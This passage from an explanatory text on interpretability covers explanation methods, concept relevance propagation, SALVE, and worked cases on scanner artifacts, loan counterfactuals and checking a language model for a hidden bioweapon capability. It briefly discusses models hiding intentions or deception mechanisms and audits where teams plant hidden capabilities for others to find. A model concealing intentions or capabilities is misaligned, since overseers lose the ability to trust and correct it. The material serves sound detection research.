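| Mechanistic | How does the network compute its answer? | Circuits; sparse features with interventions | Weights and activations, with the ability to change them | Predict the effects of new interventions and unusual inputs | Taking part of a mechanism for all of it |
| Archetypal | What does the network treat as typical or ideal? | Activation maximization; real exemplars | Gradients for generated inputs, outputs for real ones | Vary the starting point and prior; compare with ordinary and borderline members | Taking the highest-scoring input for an average one |
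| Feature relevance | What in this input contributed to this score? | Integrated gradients, LRP, Shapley values, occlusion | Outputs, gradients or all activations, depending on the method | Make realistic changes to the input; use planted signals | Reading a share of the score as the effect of a change |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the outcome? | Search for the nearest input with another outcome | Outputs | Run the changed input; check that the change is possible | Expecting a change in the score to change the world |
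| Training-data attribution | Which examples taught the network this? | TracIn, influence functions, text search | Training data and usually gradients | Retrain without the examples | Assuming that similar examples were influential |
| Concept-based | Does the network use this idea? | Concept activation vectors | Activations and gradients | Remove or strengthen the concept inside the network | Assuming that the network uses whatever a probe can detect |

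### When is mechanistic analysis necessary?

The first row of the table is usually the most expensive, in researchers' time as well as computation. Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic analysis most needed for four purposes:

- finding intentions that a model's outputs do not reveal
- understanding how a behavior arises
- guaranteeing safety on inputs unlike those tested
- verifying that a capability is absent

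For many other purposes, they consider less demanding methods adequate. Behavioral tests can screen for problems and show whether an update has made the model worse. Relevance scores can help with debugging and deciding what to investigate, and probes can give early warning of a known problem.

A single success proves that a model can do something, but even a thousand failures don't prove that it can't, because there may be a prompt that works and that nobody has found. If a network has only four possible inputs, we can settle the question by testing them all, without studying its internals, but a language model has far too many inputs for that.

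Mechanistic analysis cannot currently prove that a large model lacks a particular mechanism, because that would require an account of everything relevant the model can do, and nobody has one. For example, if researchers find no mechanism for deception in a replacement model, the original may still have one.

Barez and colleagues also ask whether anyone would need to understand the mechanism if another method could guarantee safety. They report no agreement on this, but expect mechanistic analysis to remain necessary in the near term for failures that behavioral tests miss.

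### Techniques that serve two goals

Some techniques make up for the weakness of one kind of explanation by adding another. Concept relevance propagation addresses the problem that a heatmap shows where a network found evidence but not what it found there. It runs LRP backward from the output, but at a chosen layer it lets relevance through only at selected channels, which are groups of units that apply the same filter across the image:

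$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_j\,R_j$$

Here z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j, z_j is the total that j received, and δ_j is 1 for units in a selected channel and 0 for others. Suppose a bird picture has a score of 10, with one channel carrying 6 of it and another carrying 4. The method produces one heatmap that distributes the 6 and another that distributes the 4, and the two add up to the ordinary heatmap.

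The technique then shows what a channel stands for by displaying real images in which the channel was most relevant to an answer. It does not choose the images that activate the channel most, because a channel can be very active without affecting the answer. For the northern flicker, a woodpecker, the channels seemed to represent a red spot and black eyes on the head and dots on the body.

The method also helped researchers investigate an image classifier that used white lettering in pictures to identify safes. When they switched off the 20 most relevant channels, the classifier still recognized the safe, so the lettering helped but was not decisive. One of the channels also responded to pumas' whiskers and spiders' webs, so deleting it could have made the classifier less accurate on other images.

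In a user study, participants judged whether a black border had influenced a classifier. When it had, they were right 89 percent of the time with concept relevance propagation, 75 percent with GradCAM and 54 percent with integrated gradients. When it had not, the figures were 73, 53 and 50 percent. Participants found concept relevance propagation the least clear and were slightly more confident with integrated gradients, even though their accuracy with it was close to chance. They knew to look for a border, so the study does not show that concept relevance propagation would reveal an unknown artifact.

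Prototypical relevance propagation combines relevance with built-in prototypes. ProtoPNet normally shows where an image matches a prototype by enlarging a coarse grid of similarities to the size of the image. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) instead passes the similarity score back through the network to the pixels, as in LRP. On a horse picture with a photographer's tag, ProtoPNet's display highlighted a corner that contained both the tag and some grass, while the new heatmap singled out the text.

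Gautam and colleagues found that most of the prototypes had picked up the tag, so deleting the one that represents it would not be enough to repair the network. They propose treating the heatmaps for a class's prototypes as several views of each training image, grouping the images by these views and removing the contaminated images. The technique only works on networks with prototypes, so someone with an ordinary network would have to modify and retrain it first.

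*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) connects archetypes to mechanism. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the final layer of an image classifier, then used activation maximization to show what each feature represented. For one feature, the resulting images showed round objects with the texture of golf balls. A heatmap showed where the feature appeared in real pictures.

He then tested the features by permanently editing the final layer. To suppress a feature, he changed the weight w_ij from activation j to class i to

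$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\,1-\alpha|c_j|)$$

where c_j measures how strongly the feature involves activation j, and α sets the strength of the edit. A weight of 2 with c_j = 0.5 falls to 1 when α is 1, and to 0 when α is 2. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced the network's accuracy on churches almost to zero, with little effect on other classes. Suppressing a "tower" feature mainly hurt its recognition of petrol pumps, some of which look like columns, while churches were hardly affected.

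These edits are much better evidence than the generated pictures alone. However, they are made at the last step, where a feature can be almost the same as a class. They show that the network's answer depends on something like "church", but not how the earlier layers detect one. The edit also shrinks every weight from an activation involved in the feature, so it can affect other features that share those activations.

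### A hospital that suspects its scanner

A hospital with two scanners must decide whether to use its Alzheimer's classifier on patients from both, but worries that the classifier responds to differences between the scanners. It needs to know whether the same brain gets a different score in each scanner, and it can find out from the classifier's outputs alone.

The hospital should scan some people in both machines and compare the scores. It should also scan the same person twice in one machine to measure ordinary noise. Suppose the threshold for a diagnosis is 5, and one patient scores 5.6 in the first machine and 4.3 in the second. If repeat scans in one machine differ by only 0.1, a consistent gap of 1.3 between machines is a serious problem.

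If the hospital cannot rescan anyone, it can look for the artifact in existing scans. Heatmaps grouped by similarity, or an archetype made with a weak prior, may suggest a candidate such as a bright line near the edge. The hospital should then test the candidate by adding the line to scans from one machine and removing it from scans from the other, because heatmaps can highlight an artifact that a network ignores.

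### A researcher looking for signs of disease

A researcher wants to choose brain measurements for a follow-up study of Alzheimer's disease. Her question is about patients, so she should start by comparing them directly with similar healthy people, without using a network.

A network becomes useful if it predicts the diagnosis better than simple models do, including for patients from other hospitals. It may then rely on a combination of measurements that comparing one measurement at a time would miss. Scores for pairs of features can suggest such combinations, and an archetype made with a good model of the data can suggest what the measurements in a combination look like together.

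Ordinary relevance scores are risky here because they can highlight suppressor variables. The researcher should check the proposed sign in new patients and healthy people, whatever technique she uses.

### An applicant whose loan the bank refused

An applicant wants to know what to do before she reapplies for a loan. Suppose the bank's model subtracts twice her debt from her income, both in thousands of dollars, and approves applicants who score at least 30. She earns 40 and owes 10, so she scores 20.

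The average successful applicant earns 50, owes 9 and scores 32. Relative to this average, her Shapley values are −10 for income and −2 for debt. Repaying 5 of her debt would get her the loan without any increase in income, but she might conclude from these values that her debt hardly matters.

A counterfactual search is therefore the better choice. The nearest approved application has an income of 42 and a debt of 6. If she cannot earn more, the bank should search only for changes she can make, which gives a debt of 5. Running the changed application through the model tests whether it would be approved. She should also ask whether the bank will still use the same model when she reapplies.

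If she suspects discrimination instead, she needs a different investigation. Changing the recorded sex on her application would show whether the model responds directly to that entry. It would not show whether other entries, such as occupation, act as proxies for sex, so someone would also have to compare outcomes for similarly qualified men and women.

### A developer checking for a hidden capability

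A developer must decide whether to release a language model that might be able to help someone build a biological weapon. They need to know whether the model has this capability under any conditions, including ones they have not thought of.

The easiest first step is to try to elicit the capability with varied prompts, then with further training. If this succeeds, the developer has an answer without needing to find a mechanism. Further training matters because common ways of making a model forget something may only suppress it, as Barez and colleagues explain. They also describe models with 6.9 billion parameters, originally trained to prevent such a capability, that still resisted acquiring it after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This is much stronger evidence that the capability is absent than a refusal to answer. However, a model that lacks the knowledge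 might obtain it through a tool such as online search, so the developer should test the model with the tools it will have.

If the capability does not appear, the developer should examine the model's internals. They can use probes to check for known warning signs, and sparse features to look for signs that nobody specified in advance. They can then intervene on a suspicious feature to test whether it affects the output.

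The developer can test how reliable a negative result is by having one team plant hidden capabilities in copies of the model and another team search for them. If the searchers find only six out of ten, their failure to find anything in the real model is weak evidence that nothing is there. Finding all ten would make that evidence stronger, though planted capabilities may be easier to find than real ones.
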